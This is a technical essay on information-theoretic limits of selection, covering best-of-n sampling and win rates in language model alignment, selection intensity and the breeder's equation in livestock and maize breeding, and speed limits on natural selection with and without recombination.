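The assumption of unique scores rules out pass-or-fail tests, which give many answers the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the upper bound without that assumption and without requiring a finite set of answers. The proof compares scores to the lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at a constant rate. The distribution of the longest lifetime among n such bulbs diverges from the distribution of a single bulb's lifetime by exactly ln(n) − (n−1)/n nats. Any set of scores can be produced from bulb lifetimes by a rule that never reverses their order, and by the data-processing inequality such a rule cannot increase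 the divergence.

The bound becomes an equality if every answer has a different score and the scores are distributed continuously, so that no single score has positive probability. A model that writes answers of limited length can produce only finitely many of them, so the formula is then at best a very close approximation.

Mroueh's weaker assumption is that selection does not change the relative frequencies of answers with equal scores. This holds when a program breaks ties at random or keeps the tied answer it drew first. The shift in the answers then equals the shift in the scores, so we can treat all answers with the same score as a single answer.

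Forgetting to do so can spoil an otherwise careful estimate. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in a quarter of its attempts, and a program draws 8 solutions and prints one that passes a check, or any of them if all fail. The solutions are long and no two are worded alike, so each has a minute probability, and the estimator returns the formula's 1.74 bits. But the check gives only two scores. Correct solutions go from 25% of attempts to 90% of printed answers. With α for the share before selection and η for the share after it, the divergence is

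η log2(η/α) + (1−η) log2((1−η)/(1−α)),

where η = 1 − (1−α)ⁿ. This comes to 1.37 bits, and it stays below 2 bits however large n becomes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same expression as a lower bound on the divergence of any new model that raises the success rate from α to η. For best-of-n sampling with random tie-breaking, it is exact.

### Other measures of the shift

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when particular kinds of answer change a lot. Mroueh applied his argument to several other measures. The table gives his limits, with values for n = 8.

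| Measure | Limit | Value at n = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | ln(n) − (n−1)/n | 1.74 bits |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | ln( n²/(2n−1) ) | 2.09 bits |
| KL divergence in the reverse order | n − 1 − ln(n) | 7.10 bits |
| Chi-squared divergence | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 3.27 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.65 |

Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any one kind of answer. Best-of-8 sampling can therefore raise or lower the frequency of a feature by at most 65 percentage points. The largest increase occurs when 26% of the original answers have the feature and the scorer always prefers it, which raises its frequency to 91%. A feature with starting frequency f can reach at most 1 − (1−f)ⁿ, because at least one of the n draws must have it. A phrase in 5% of answers can reach 34% under best-of-8, slightly less than the 40% it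 could reach if we kept only the top eighth of all answers.

The reverse KL divergence is finite because best-of-n sampling makes poor answers rare but still possible. It grows almost in proportion to n, so mixing up the order of the two distributions causes a much larger error here than it did for the biased coin.

### Win rate

Papers on language models usually treat these bits as a drawback, because a model that stays close to the original is more likely to keep its other abilities. To measure the benefit, many report a win rate, the probability that a selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the original model, with a tie counting as half a win.

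Best-of-n sampling has a win rate of at most n/(n+1) against the original model. If we draw n+1 answers from that model, and assign n to best-of-n and the last to the original model, each answer is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-n can win only if the best answer is among its n, which has probability n/(n+1). The upper limit is therefore 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64.

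Ties and repeats lower the win rate, but much less than they lower the divergence. Beirami and colleagues prove that the true win rate is within (n−1)δ/2 of the limit. If the best answer has probability ε, the win rate levels off at 1 − ε/2 as n grows. In the example with two answers, it levels off at 75%, because the original model also gives the better answer half the time. The same scorer is used to pick the answers and to compare them, so a high win rate is not evidence that the scorer is good.

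The win rate also gives a fairer comparison between best-of-n and a fixed threshold. Rewind-and-repeat has a win rate of 1 − w/2. When its threshold is set to shift the answers by 1.74 bits, the same as best-of-8, it wins 85% of the time, against 89% for best-of-8, but needs only 3.3 draws on average instead of 8. With a threshold that takes 8 draws on average, it wins 94% of the time and shifts the answers by 3 bits. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is better for staying close to the original model, while the threshold is better for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing.

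They also point out that earlier papers that plotted win rate or score against the formula overstated how far best-of-n had moved the model, so its true trade-off is at least as good as those papers reported.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n sampling picks one answer from the batch at random, giving an answer with score r a probability proportional to e^(βr). Setting β to zero makes every answer in the batch equally likely, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method as a way to approximate the tilted distribution, which is the original distribution with every answer's probability multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled. No other distribution with the same KL divergence from the original has a higher average score. The paper proves that the divergence between the tilted distribution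 and soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n when β is fixed.

There are three ways to limit how far soft best-of-n moves the answers. The quickest needs only the range of the scores. If they lie between 0 and R, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a limit of

ln( n / (1 + (n−1) e^(−βR)) ) nats.

This limit again follows the rule log2(a_max/p). Here a_max is 1/(1 + (n−1)e^(−βR)), the highest possible chance of being picked, which an answer has when it gets the top score and all the others in its batch get the lowest. The limit is often loose. For n = 8, R = 1 and β = 2 it is 2.04 bits, but soft selection cannot exceed the 1.74 bits that ordinary best-of-8 can reach, because the answer it picks never ranks above the top scorer in the batch.

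A tighter limit uses the scores in actual batches. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that the divergence is at most the average, over batches, of log2(n) minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. If four answers have selection probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 1.36 bits and the batch contributes 0.64 bits. For ordinary best-of-n, the entropy is zero, so the limit is again log2(n). As before, the limit exceeds the divergence because part of the information in the choice concerns the answers that were not selected.

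The same paper shows that the divergence of soft best-of-n never exceeds that of the tilted distribution. Suppose half of a model's answers score 1, half score 0, and β is 2. The tilted distribution gives the better half a probability of 88%, a shift of 0.47 bits, so soft best-of-n stays below 0.47 bits at any n. The entropy limit can exceed the tilted one, but by less than 1 bit, and a numerical search in the paper suggests that the largest excess is nearer 0.2 bits. The paper also tests the limits on a small model with eight possible answers, where the true divergence can be calculated. The entropy limit stayed close to the true divergence whether the high scores went to common answers or rare ones, while the limit based on the range of scores was the same in every case.

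Ordinary best-of-n can match the tilted distribution exactly, but only for one shape of score distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that the score r must equal a constant plus a multiple of log u, where u is the answer's rank. Multiplying each answer's probability by e^(βr) then has the same effect as multiplying it by u^(n−1). The paper also proves that the per-token difference between the two methods approaches zero as texts get longer, if each token depends only on a limited stretch of earlier text and the score adds up along the text. But n must grow exponentially with length, so at 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer would require e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10^21.

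### Choosing a formula

1. **Check how the program selects.** Use log2(1/w) for a fixed threshold that a share w of answers pass. If a program keeps the top k of a large batch, log2(n/k) is close once k reaches a hundred or so. For soft best-of-n, use log2(n) minus the average entropy, or the ordinary best-of-n formula if that is lower. The remaining steps are for ordinary best-of-n.

2. **Check that the draws are independent.** A program that forces variety within a batch can exceed the formula. If one of two answers always came from the better half of the ranks and the other from the worse half, the winner would always come from the better half, a shift of 1 bit instead of 0.28. The ceiling of log2(n) still applies, as long as an answer picked at random from the batch follows the base distribution.

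3. **Look for ties.** Group answers with the same score and treat each group as one answer from here on. If there are only two groups, as with a pass-or-fail test, calculate the divergence exactly from the pass rate.

4. **Count repeats.** Find the average number of pairs per batch that fall in the same group, and multiply it by four. If the result is small compared with ln(n) − (n−1)/n, that formula is accurate enough.

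5. **Otherwise, use the winner's probability.** Calculate d(ε) for each winning answer, or for its whole group if there are ties, and average over batches. Use ln(s/ε) instead if the figure has to be a proven upper bound. When the probability of the best possible answer is known, d(ε) with that value is both proven and tighter than the formula.

6. **Average over prompts last.** A question with one obvious answer may allow a fraction of a bit where a request for a poem allows nearly the full amount. Applying the formula once to a mixed set of prompts gives a valid upper limit for their average, but it can be far too high for the short factual questions.

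## Estimating the gain in a breeding programme

A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest fifth of his sheep shifts the distribution of parents' weights by 2.32 bits, but he wants to know how much heavier the next generation will be. If the flock's weights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 8 kg, the chosen sheep are on average 11.2 kg heavier than the flock. If weight has a heritability of 0.3, the offspring inherit on average 30% of that advantage, so they will be about 3.4 kg heavier than the flock. The log2(1/p) bound limits both the parents' 11.2 kg gain and the offspring's 3.4 kg gain.

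### From bits to standard deviations

Breeders measure the first of these gains in standard deviations and call it the selection intensity, i. For the sheep it is 11.2/8, or 1.40. If a trait is normally distributed and the cut-off lies c standard deviations above the mean,

i = φ(c)/p, where φ(c) = e^(−c²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off.

The formula comes from integrating x φ(x) from the cut-off c upwards, which gives φ(c), and dividing by the share of animals above c. If a breeder keeps the top fifth, c is 0.84 and φ(c) is 0.280, so i is 0.280/0.2 = 1.40.

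The log2(1/p) bound limits i. Let x be a candidate's score in standard deviations from the mean, and let λ be any positive number.

1. By Jensen's inequality, e^(λi) is at most the average of e^(λx) over the survivors.
2. That average is at most 1/p times the average over all candidates, because selection makes no type more than 1/p times as common.
3. For a normal trait, the average of e^(λx) over all candidates is e^(λ²/2).
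4. Taking logs gives λi ≤ λ²/2 + ln(1/p), so i ≤ λ/2 + ln(1/p)/λ. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln(1/p)), and there it equals √(2 ln(1/p)).

| Kept fraction | Ceiling in bits | Selection intensity, i | Limit, √(2 ln(1/p)) | i per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 1.40 | 1.79 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.76 | 2.15 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 0.40 |
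| 0.001 | 9.97 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 0.34 |

The limit grows only as the square root of the number of bits. If the farmer keeps one sheep in ten, the parents are 14 kg above the flock's average. Keeping one in a hundred doubles the bits but adds only 7 kg, and keeping one in a thousand adds 6 kg more. Each step requires ten times as many sheep for every parent.

Truncation never quite reaches the limit. Raising the mean by i standard deviations takes at least i²/2 nats, which is the amount needed to slide the whole bell curve to the right without changing its shape. For the heaviest fifth, this minimum is 1.41 bits. The other 0.91 bits go into changing the shape, because the survivors' distribution has a sharp edge at the cut-off and is much narrower than the original. Truncation still gives the highest mean for a given kept fraction.

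The same square root appears outside breeding. Mroueh proves that if the scores of a language model's answers have tails no heavier than those of a normal curve with standard deviation σ, any procedure that shifts the answers by D nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2D).

The values for small groups are a little lower than those in the table. The best of 5 animals averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 for the top fifth of a very large herd. The top 12 of 60 average about 1.38.

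Selecting for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. If a breeder ranks animals by the sum of k uncorrelated traits with equal spread, the sum rises by i of its standard deviations, but each trait rises by only i/√k of its own. With four traits, each rises by i/2.

### Traits that do not follow a bell curve

The square root depends on the normal curve's thin tails. The table gives the selection intensity for four shapes of distribution.

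| Distribution of the trait | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 1.39 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Normal | 1.40 | 2.67 | 3.37 |
| Exponential | 1.61 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Power law with exponent 3 | 1.23 | 6.31 | 15.59 |

A uniformly distributed trait has a maximum, so stricter selection soon adds little, and the gain can never exceed √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations. With an exponential distribution, i equals ln(1/p), so every bit adds 0.69 standard deviations. Mroueh's limit for tails of this type has a square-root term and a second term proportional to the divergence, which becomes the larger of the two when the divergence is large.

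Under a power law, each extra bit of selection adds more gain than the last. If the share of candidates above a value x falls as 1/x³, the average of the survivors is (1/p)^(1/3) times the average of all candidates, so it doubles with every 3 bits. An estimate of the gain from very strict selection is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the tail. The normal and power-law estimates of the gain are close at p = 0.2, but differ by a factor of nearly five at p = 0.001.

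For any trait with a finite variance, i is at most √((1−p)/p), which is 2 when p is 0.2 and 31.6 when p is 0.001. A yes-or-no trait reaches this limit if exactly a fraction p of the candidates have the trait and selection keeps all of them.

### The breeder's equation

Offspring do not inherit all of their parents' advantage. An animal's breeding value is the part of its trait that comes from the additive effects of its genes, and on average its young receive half of it from each parent. The rest comes from feeding, weather, illness, errors of measurement and combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variance in the trait that comes from breeding values. The breeder's equation gives the response R, which is the change in the average from one generation to the next:

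R = h² S = h² i σ.

Here S is the selection differential, the average of the chosen parents minus the average of all candidates, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait. For the sheep, R is 0.3 × 1.40 × 8, or 3.4 kg. In practice the equation tends to overestimate the gain. *Selection Response*, a textbook chapter on plant breeding, says that realized gains are always smaller than predicted ones.

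Heritability also determines how many of the bits reach the genes. The correlation between an animal's weight and its breeding value is h, the square root of heritability. When the farmer keeps the heaviest fifth, their average breeding value rises by h × i, or 0.548 × 1.40 = 0.77 genetic standard deviations. Their variance falls too, to 1 − h² i(i − c), which is 0.77 of what it was. For two normal curves whose means differ by m standard deviations and whose variances have the ratio v, the KL divergence is

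½ (m² + v − 1 − ln v) nats.

This comes to 0.31 nats, or 0.45 bits, less than a fifth of the upper bound. Almost all of it, 0.42 bits, comes from the higher mean. Treating the chosen animals' breeding values as normal introduces an error of less than 0.001 bits.

By the chain rule, the 2.32-bit shift in weight is the sum of the shift in breeding values and the average shift in weight among animals with the same breeding value. The second part, which makes up the other 1.87 bits, is luck. The heaviest sheep had better pasture and fewer illnesses than other sheep with equally good genes, so the farmer selected for luck as well as genes.

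| Heritability | Response, in standard deviations of the trait | Shift in breeding values | Share of the 2.32-bit ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 bits | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.45 bits | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 bits | 34% |
| 1.0 | 1.40 | 2.32 bits | 100% |

If trait and breeding value are jointly normal, multiplying the log2(1/p) ceiling by the heritability, h², gives a quick upper limit, in bits, on the shift in breeding values. This follows from a sharper form of the data-processing inequality. With a heritability of 0.3 and a kept fraction of 0.2, the limit is 0.70 bits.

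### When only one sex is selected

If the farmer chooses his rams but breeds from every ewe, the lambs inherit only half the advantage. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, averages the selection intensities of the two sexes when they differ. Choosing the heaviest fifth of rams and all the ewes gives an average i of 0.70, so the response falls from 3.4 kg to 1.7 kg.

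When the farmer selects both sexes, the lambs' breeding values shift by 0.43 bits, slightly less than the parents' 0.45 because the shuffling of genes restores some of the variation. When the farmer selects only the rams, the shift is 0.11 bits. Selecting one sex halves the change in the mean, and halving a small change in the mean divides its divergence by four.

Because returns diminish, a breeder who can choose freely should select both sexes about equally. Keeping 1% of males and 50% of females has a combined ceiling of 7.64 bits and an average intensity of 1.73. Keeping 7% of each has almost the same combined ceiling but an average intensity of about 1.9. Livestock breeders can rarely do this, because one bull can sire thousands of calves with artificial insemination, while they must keep most cows to maintain the herd.

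### A dairy scheme

Bulls give no milk, so breeders estimate their breeding values from other evidence. In a progeny test, they wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk and judge him by their yields. In genomic selection, they predict his breeding value from DNA markers soon after birth. With either method, the accuracy r, which is the correlation between the estimated and true breeding values, takes the place of h. The selected parents' breeding values then exceed the average by i × r genetic standard deviations, and the gain in bits at the level of breeding values is at most r² times the log2(1/p) ceiling.

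The standard calculation for dairy cattle treats four groups of parents separately, because breeders select the parents of future bulls much more strictly than the parents of ordinary cows. The yearly response is the sum of the four groups' genetic advantages divided by the sum of their average ages when their offspring are born. The figures below are invented round numbers for a genomic scheme.

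| Parents | Kept | Ceiling | i | Accuracy | Genetic advantage, i × r | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sires of bulls | 2% | 5.64 bits | 2.42 | 0.7 | 1.69 | 2 |
| Dams of bulls | 2% | 5.64 bits | 2.42 | 0.7 | 1.69 | 2 |
| Sires of cows | 5% | 4.32 bits | 2.06 | 0.7 | 1.44 | 3 |
| Dams of cows | 85% | 0.23 bits | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 4 |

The advantages add up to 4.97 genetic standard deviations and the ages to 11 years, so the herd improves by 0.45 genetic standard deviations a year. The dams of cows contribute less than 3% of the total advantage but more than a third of the 11 years.

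If a progeny test raised the accuracy for both groups of sires to 0.9 but also raised their ages to six years, the advantages would total 5.87 over 18 years, or 0.33 a year. For the sires of bulls, at most 4.6 of the 5.64 bits would reach the breeding values, compared with at most 2.8 under genomic selection. The progeny test would lose fewer bits per generation than genomic selection but improve the herd more slowly.

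### A hundred generations of maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize at the University of Illinois for the oil and protein in its kernels. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the results. Breeders developed four strains from one variety, Burr's White, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. By 2005 the high-oil strain had completed 106 generations. For most of that time the breeders kept about one ear in five, most recently 12 of 60, so the ceiling was 2.32 bits per generation for each ear kept. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's data file *Number of ears analyzed, the number of ears saved* (2007) can be used to calculate the ceiling for each year from 1896 to 2004.

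The high-oil strain went from about 47 g of oil per kg to 224 g in generation 100. Over the first nine generations it gained 2.2 g/kg per generation with a realized heritability (response divided by selection differential) of 0.50, so the selection differential was about 4.4 g/kg. Dudley reports that the high and low strains were 140.6 g/kg apart after 61 generations, or 34 standard deviations of the original variety, so one standard deviation was about 4.1 g/kg. The chosen ears were therefore about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on average, whereas selecting strictly the top fifth would give 1.4.

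With a heritability of 0.50, the genetic standard deviation is 2.9 g/kg. Each early generation therefore shifted the average breeding value by about 0.75 genetic standard deviations, which is roughly 0.4 bits, or 18% of the log2(1/p) bound. This estimate is rough because the early response has a margin of error of about a third.

Between generations 59 and 88 the realized heritability was only 0.08. At that heritability, selecting exactly the top fifth shifts breeding values by about 0.11 bits, or 5% of the ceiling. Yet from generation 59 to 100 the strain gained 1.6 g/kg of oil per generation, nearly three quarters of the early rate. With a heritability of 0.08, that response requires a selection differential of about 20 g/kg. The ears varied much more in oil content by then, a trend already visible in the high strains in 1929, so a small shift in standard deviations was still a large shift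 in grams.

The low-oil strain had the same realized heritability of 0.08, but its oil content changed by a statistically insignificant 0.1 g/kg per generation. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* puts its oil content at almost 0%. The breeders could still select one ear in five, the full 2.32 bits, but there was almost no oil left to remove.

### Comparing the total response with the ceilings

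As with the blue-eyed and brown-eyed animals, the KL divergences from one generation to the next add up to far less than the divergence between the first and last generations. If the spread is unchanged, ten generations that each move the mean by 0.4 standard deviations have divergences of about 0.115 bits each, which add up to 1.15 bits. The mean has then moved by 4 standard deviations, and the divergence from the starting population is 11.5 bits. This divergence grows with the square of the number of generations because it is proportional to the square of the distance the mean has moved.

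Over 100 generations, this method instead overestimates the gain. The high-oil strain ended about 43 standard deviations above Burr's White, which would correspond to about 1,300 bits under a normal curve. The normal curve describes most of a population well, but it is a poor guide to such extreme plants because only a limited number of genes affect oil.

Counting the genes gives a more believable figure. From data up to generation 76, Dudley estimated that 54 genes separated the high-oil and low-oil strains, and that the high-oil version of each had a frequency of 0.25 in Burr's White. A plant has two copies of each gene, so the probability that a random Burr's White plant had the high-oil version in all 108 places was 0.25^108, which corresponds to 216 bits. Keeping one ear in five for 76 rounds can gain at most 176 bits.

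The total can exceed the sum of the ceilings because that sum is a limit only for asexual descent, and maize reproduces sexually. Recombination can give one plant favourable genes that selection preserved in different lines of descent.

The figure of 216 bits is still approximate because it assumes that the high-oil strain has every favourable gene and that the genes vary independently. The estimated number of genes also rose to 69 by generation 90 as oil content continued to increase. But evidence from DNA markers supports the general picture of many genes with small effects. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high and low strains that revealed at least 50 regions of the genome affecting oil, none responsible for more than 2% of the difference.

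Dudley thinks many genes with initially rare favourable versions can explain why the response lasted so long, and that interactions between genes probably helped. Others have argued that new mutations were necessary. Growing conditions also mattered in the high-protein strain. After the breeders added nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, the response rose from 1.4 to 2.6 g/kg per generation and the realized heritability from 0.07 to 0.12. Dudley suggests that the extra nitrogen allowed genes for high protein to show their effect, so that more of the bits from selection went to the genes even though the fraction kept was the same.

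*Genetic dissection of QTLs for oil content in four maize DH populations* reports that oil content in another maize population, Beijing High Oil, rose from 4.71% to 15.55% in 18 cycles. This is 0.6 percentage points per cycle, more than three times the Illinois average. The difference could come from the kept fraction, the heritability or the amount of variation at the start, so the faster response alone is not evidence of stricter selection.

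### The cost of keeping too few

If a breeder keeps only the best two animals, the population loses any useful gene variant that neither of them carries. Two parents have four copies of each gene between them, so a variant with a frequency of 5% has only a 19% chance of being present. Stricter selection raises the immediate response, but it leaves fewer parents, so the population loses more useful variants by chance.

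Robertson worked out how this affects the final limit. Suppose that the two versions of a gene have additive effects, and that animals with two good copies differ from animals with two bad ones by a units of the trait. Selection then gives the gene an advantage of s = i a/σ. If the good version starts at frequency q in a population with N parents per generation, the probability that it eventually takes over is

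u = (1 − e^(−2Nsq)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For a given set of genes, the final response depends only on N × i. If the breeder measures T animals and keeps a fraction p, then N = Tp and i = φ(c)/p, so N × i = T φ(c). The height of the normal curve at the cutoff, φ(c), is greatest when the cutoff is at the mean, so the breeder gets the largest final response by keeping half the animals, even though this gains at most 1 bit per round.

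The table applies this to a herd of 100 candidates per generation. The last column is for a gene with a/σ = 0.2 and a starting frequency of 0.25, assuming all parents contribute equally.

| Kept of 100 | Ceiling per round | i (immediate response) | N × i | Chance that the good gene takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 bits | 0.80 | 40 | 98% |
| 20 | 2.32 bits | 1.40 | 28 | 94% |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 1.76 | 18 | 83% |
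| 5 | 4.32 bits | 2.06 | 10 | 65% |
| 2 | 5.64 bits | 2.42 | 5 | 45% |

Keeping 2 animals instead of 50 triples the immediate response but more than halves the chance of keeping this gene. Without selection, that chance would be 25%.

The theory also predicts how long progress will last. When N × i is small and gene effects are additive, the total response is 2N times the response in the first generation, and half of it comes within about 1.4N generations. With 20 parents, the population should gain about 29 times the first generation's response in 50 generations, compared with 50 times at a constant rate. In the experiments collected in *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, the responses after 50 generations fell just below Robertson's prediction.

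Few breeders plan for the final limit. Robertson returned to the problem in 1970 and asked what fraction gives the largest response after a set number of generations, t. Frankham (1977), in *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes*, reports the result. In the notation used here, the response after t generations is

2T φ(c) (1 − e^(−t/(2Tp))) × (additive genetic variance)/σ,

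and the best p depends only on t/T. The table converts Frankham's values into generations for a programme with T = 100.

| Generations planned | Best fraction to keep | Ceiling per round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 4.3 bits |
| 9 | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| 18 | 13% | 2.9 bits |
| 36 | 19% | 2.4 bits |
| 71 | 28% | 1.8 bits |

Experiments support the general pattern that stricter selection gains more at first but can fall behind later. Ruano, Orozco and López-Fanjul (1975), in *The effect of different selection intensities on selection response in egg laying*, selected flour beetles for this trait over 32 generations. The lines that kept 5% or 10% of their beetles had the largest early gains, but those that kept 10% or 20% finished ahead. The lines that kept half gained most slowly over the whole period, because the advantage of keeping half appears only after many more generations.

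Frankham tested the theory on lines of fruit flies that had been selected for 50 generations for more bristles on the abdomen. The breeders had kept 10%, 20% or 40% of the flies. The theory ranked the lines correctly in all but one of the comparisons with t/T below about 0.18, but in none of those above it. Among lines with 100 flies measured per generation, the 20% lines were ahead at generation 12, but the 40% lines were ahead by generation 25, when the best fraction according to the theory was still 19%.

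Frankham's preferred explanation is that strict selection reduces the effective number of parents more than the theory assumes. The best animals tend to be relatives, and their offspring are more likely to be chosen, so a few families soon dominate. He had set the effective number of parents at 70% of the actual number for every line. Under selection, it should be nearer 45% when a breeder keeps 10% of the flies, 65% at 20% and 79% at 40%. This explanation is incomplete, because the lines that kept 10% should have suffered most but did not do badly. Chance differences between lines, linked genes and a few genes of large effect may also have contributed.

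Using information about relatives has a similar drawback. A family's average is often a better guide to breeding value than one animal's own record, so using it can save bits that would otherwise be lost to chance. But choosing whole families leaves fewer independent lines of descent. For fruit-fly bristles with a heritability of 0.5, Robertson calculated N × i, adjusted for accuracy, under several schemes. The result was 31 for keeping the best 20 of 100 flies on their own records, but only 9 for keeping the best 2 of 10 half-sibling families, even though the family scheme required measuring 200 flies.

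Strict selection reduces the final response less in large programmes. Keeping 5% of several thousand candidates still leaves plenty of parents, while keeping 5% of 50 leaves only two or three. Once N × i is high enough to preserve nearly all the useful genes, adding parents increases the final response little, and a wide range of kept fractions gives almost the same response.

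## Estimating the gain in a natural population

Suppose one bacterium in 1,024 carries a gene that protects it from a toxin. In every generation the toxin kills half the population but none of the carriers. Bacteria reproduce by copying themselves, so the carriers' share doubles each generation, and after 10 generations the whole population has the gene. The gene could not spread faster at this death rate, because a round of selection that keeps half the population can at most double the share of any type.

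The log2(1/p) bound is tight here. Ten generations at no more than 1 bit each can gain at most 10 bits, and the final population has shifted by exactly 10 bits from the original. In general, a fully heritable type with starting frequency f needs at least log2(1/f) / log2(1/p) generations to take over a large asexual population. The minimum would be 5 generations if the toxin killed three quarters of the bacteria each time, and 66 if it killed a tenth.

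Haldane counted deaths instead of generations. If N adults have 2N offspring and the toxin kills N of them, the takeover requires 10N deaths. For very weak selection, the total approaches N × ln(1,024), or 6.9N deaths. The 6.9 is the 10 bits expressed in nats. Kimura used 0.199 as the typical load that such replacements place on a population, or 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, the 10^8 bits that he thought higher animals had gained since the Cambrian would take about 350 million generations.

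### Ten bits or one?

One could object that selection has created at most 1 bit in this example, because there are only two types of bacterium and a single yes-or-no answer tells us which of them won. In the coding scheme of *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, for instance, two types need only the code words 0 and 1, however rare one of them was at the start.

Both figures are correct, but they use different reference distributions. Carriers were 1 in 1,024 of the starting population, so a population of only carriers has shifted by 10 bits from it. Compared with an even mix of the two types, the shift is 1 bit. The ceilings limit only the shift from the starting population.

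Hledík and colleagues use a third reference, the distribution of outcomes across many copies of a population that evolve by mutation and chance alone. They measure information as the KL divergence of the distribution under selection from this reference. If a gene starts as a single copy among 1,024 bacteria and never mutates, chance alone would spread it to the whole population in one case out of 1,024, so selection that guarantees this outcome again contributes 10 bits. If mutation instead changes each of two versions of the gene into the other at the same rate, both versions eventually become equally likely without selection. Selection can then contribute at most 1 bit to a bacterium's genotype, even though the gene was once rare.

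The starting population is the right reference for measuring how far a population has moved over a given period. The long-run outcome without selection is a better reference for estimating how much of a genome selection has determined. DNA has four possible bases at each site, so with that reference a site counts for 2 bits if selection always produces the same base there, however many times that base has been lost and regained.

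### The speed limit and sex

Worden describes the asexual case as easy to prove. He devoted most of his 1995 paper to arguing that the same limit, log2(N/2) bits per generation for N offspring per pair, also holds for sexual species. He now concedes that the mathematics was not rigorous. The limit covers all of a species' traits together, so he expects the design of a single organ such as the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation.

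MacKay's 1999 model gave a very different result. As Worden describes it, each animal has a genome of G sites, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good sites. In every generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half die. With recombination, the population gains about √G bits per generation. Worden takes the human genome to hold about 10^8 bits, so the rate for humans would be about 10,000 bits per generation.

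MacKay thought the disagreement came from how each model defined fitness. In Worden's model an animal's genes fix its chance of having offspring, while in MacKay's the animals compete with one another. Worden calls this a red herring, and he is probably right. When a population's size is constant, the make-up of the next generation depends only on the ratios between the types' chances of survival, and both kinds of model can produce these ratios.

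MacKay measured information by counting good sites, and Worden objects that this is not a proper measure. But MacKay's model eventually exceeds Worden's limit even if we use KL divergence instead.

### Ten thousand sites

Suppose a species has 10,000 sites that recombination shuffles independently. Each site has a good and a bad version, which are equally common, and each animal has one copy of every site. Animals have 5,000 good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the half with the most good versions survives, the survivors' average is 0.80 standard deviations higher, which is about 40 more good versions. This is truncation selection with p = 1/2, so the distribution of survivors has shifted by 1 bit.

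A puzzle from the comments on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* helps to explain how 1 bit can improve 40 sites. Alice has to answer a long list of true-or-false questions about which she knows nothing. Bob has seen the answer key but can send her only one bit, so he tells her whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and she gives that answer every time. If there are 10,000 questions with random answers, she gets about 5,040 right on average instead of 5,000, because the bit makes each of her answers slightly more likely to be right.

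The surviving animals now mate, and each offspring takes every site from a randomly chosen survivor. The offspring also have about 5,040 good versions on average, so each good version has a frequency of 0.504. Watkins gives a formula for the divergence of L independent sites whose good versions have a frequency q close to one half:

(2/ln 2) × L × (q − ½)² bits.

For the offspring this is 0.46 bits, less than half of the parents' 1 bit. Reshuffling keeps the change in the frequency of the good version at each site, but not the cutoff that selection made. About a fifth of the offspring have fewer than 5,000 good versions, although all their parents were in the better half of the original population.

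If the process continues, the shift from the original population grows as follows.

| Round | Survivors | Offspring after reshuffling | Sum of the ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 bits | 0.46 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2.4 bits | 1.8 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 4.7 bits | 4.1 bits | 3 bits |
| 10 | 46 bits | 46 bits | 10 bits |

From the third round on, the offspring have shifted further than the ceilings would allow in an asexual species. The frequency of each good version rises by about the same amount each round, and the divergence is proportional to the square of the total rise.

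The proof for asexual species relies on the fact that no type can become more than 1/p times as common in a round. Recombination breaks this rule. An animal with all 10,000 good versions is at most twice as likely among the survivors of the first round as it was at the start. Among their offspring, it is about 1.008^10,000, or 3 × 10^34, times as likely as at the start. Such an animal is still far too rare ever to appear, but the second round starts from a population in which some types have become much more than twice as common.

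Worden's 1995 paper, quoted in a comment on the 2007 post, argues that crossing between genomes always reduces the information in them and therefore cannot violate the limit. Each reshuffling in this example does lower the figure, by 0.54 bits, but the conclusion does not follow, because reshuffling also recreates the variation that selection used up. The next cut can then move the population more than 1 bit further from its starting point. In the second round, it raises the figure from 0.46 bits to 2.4.

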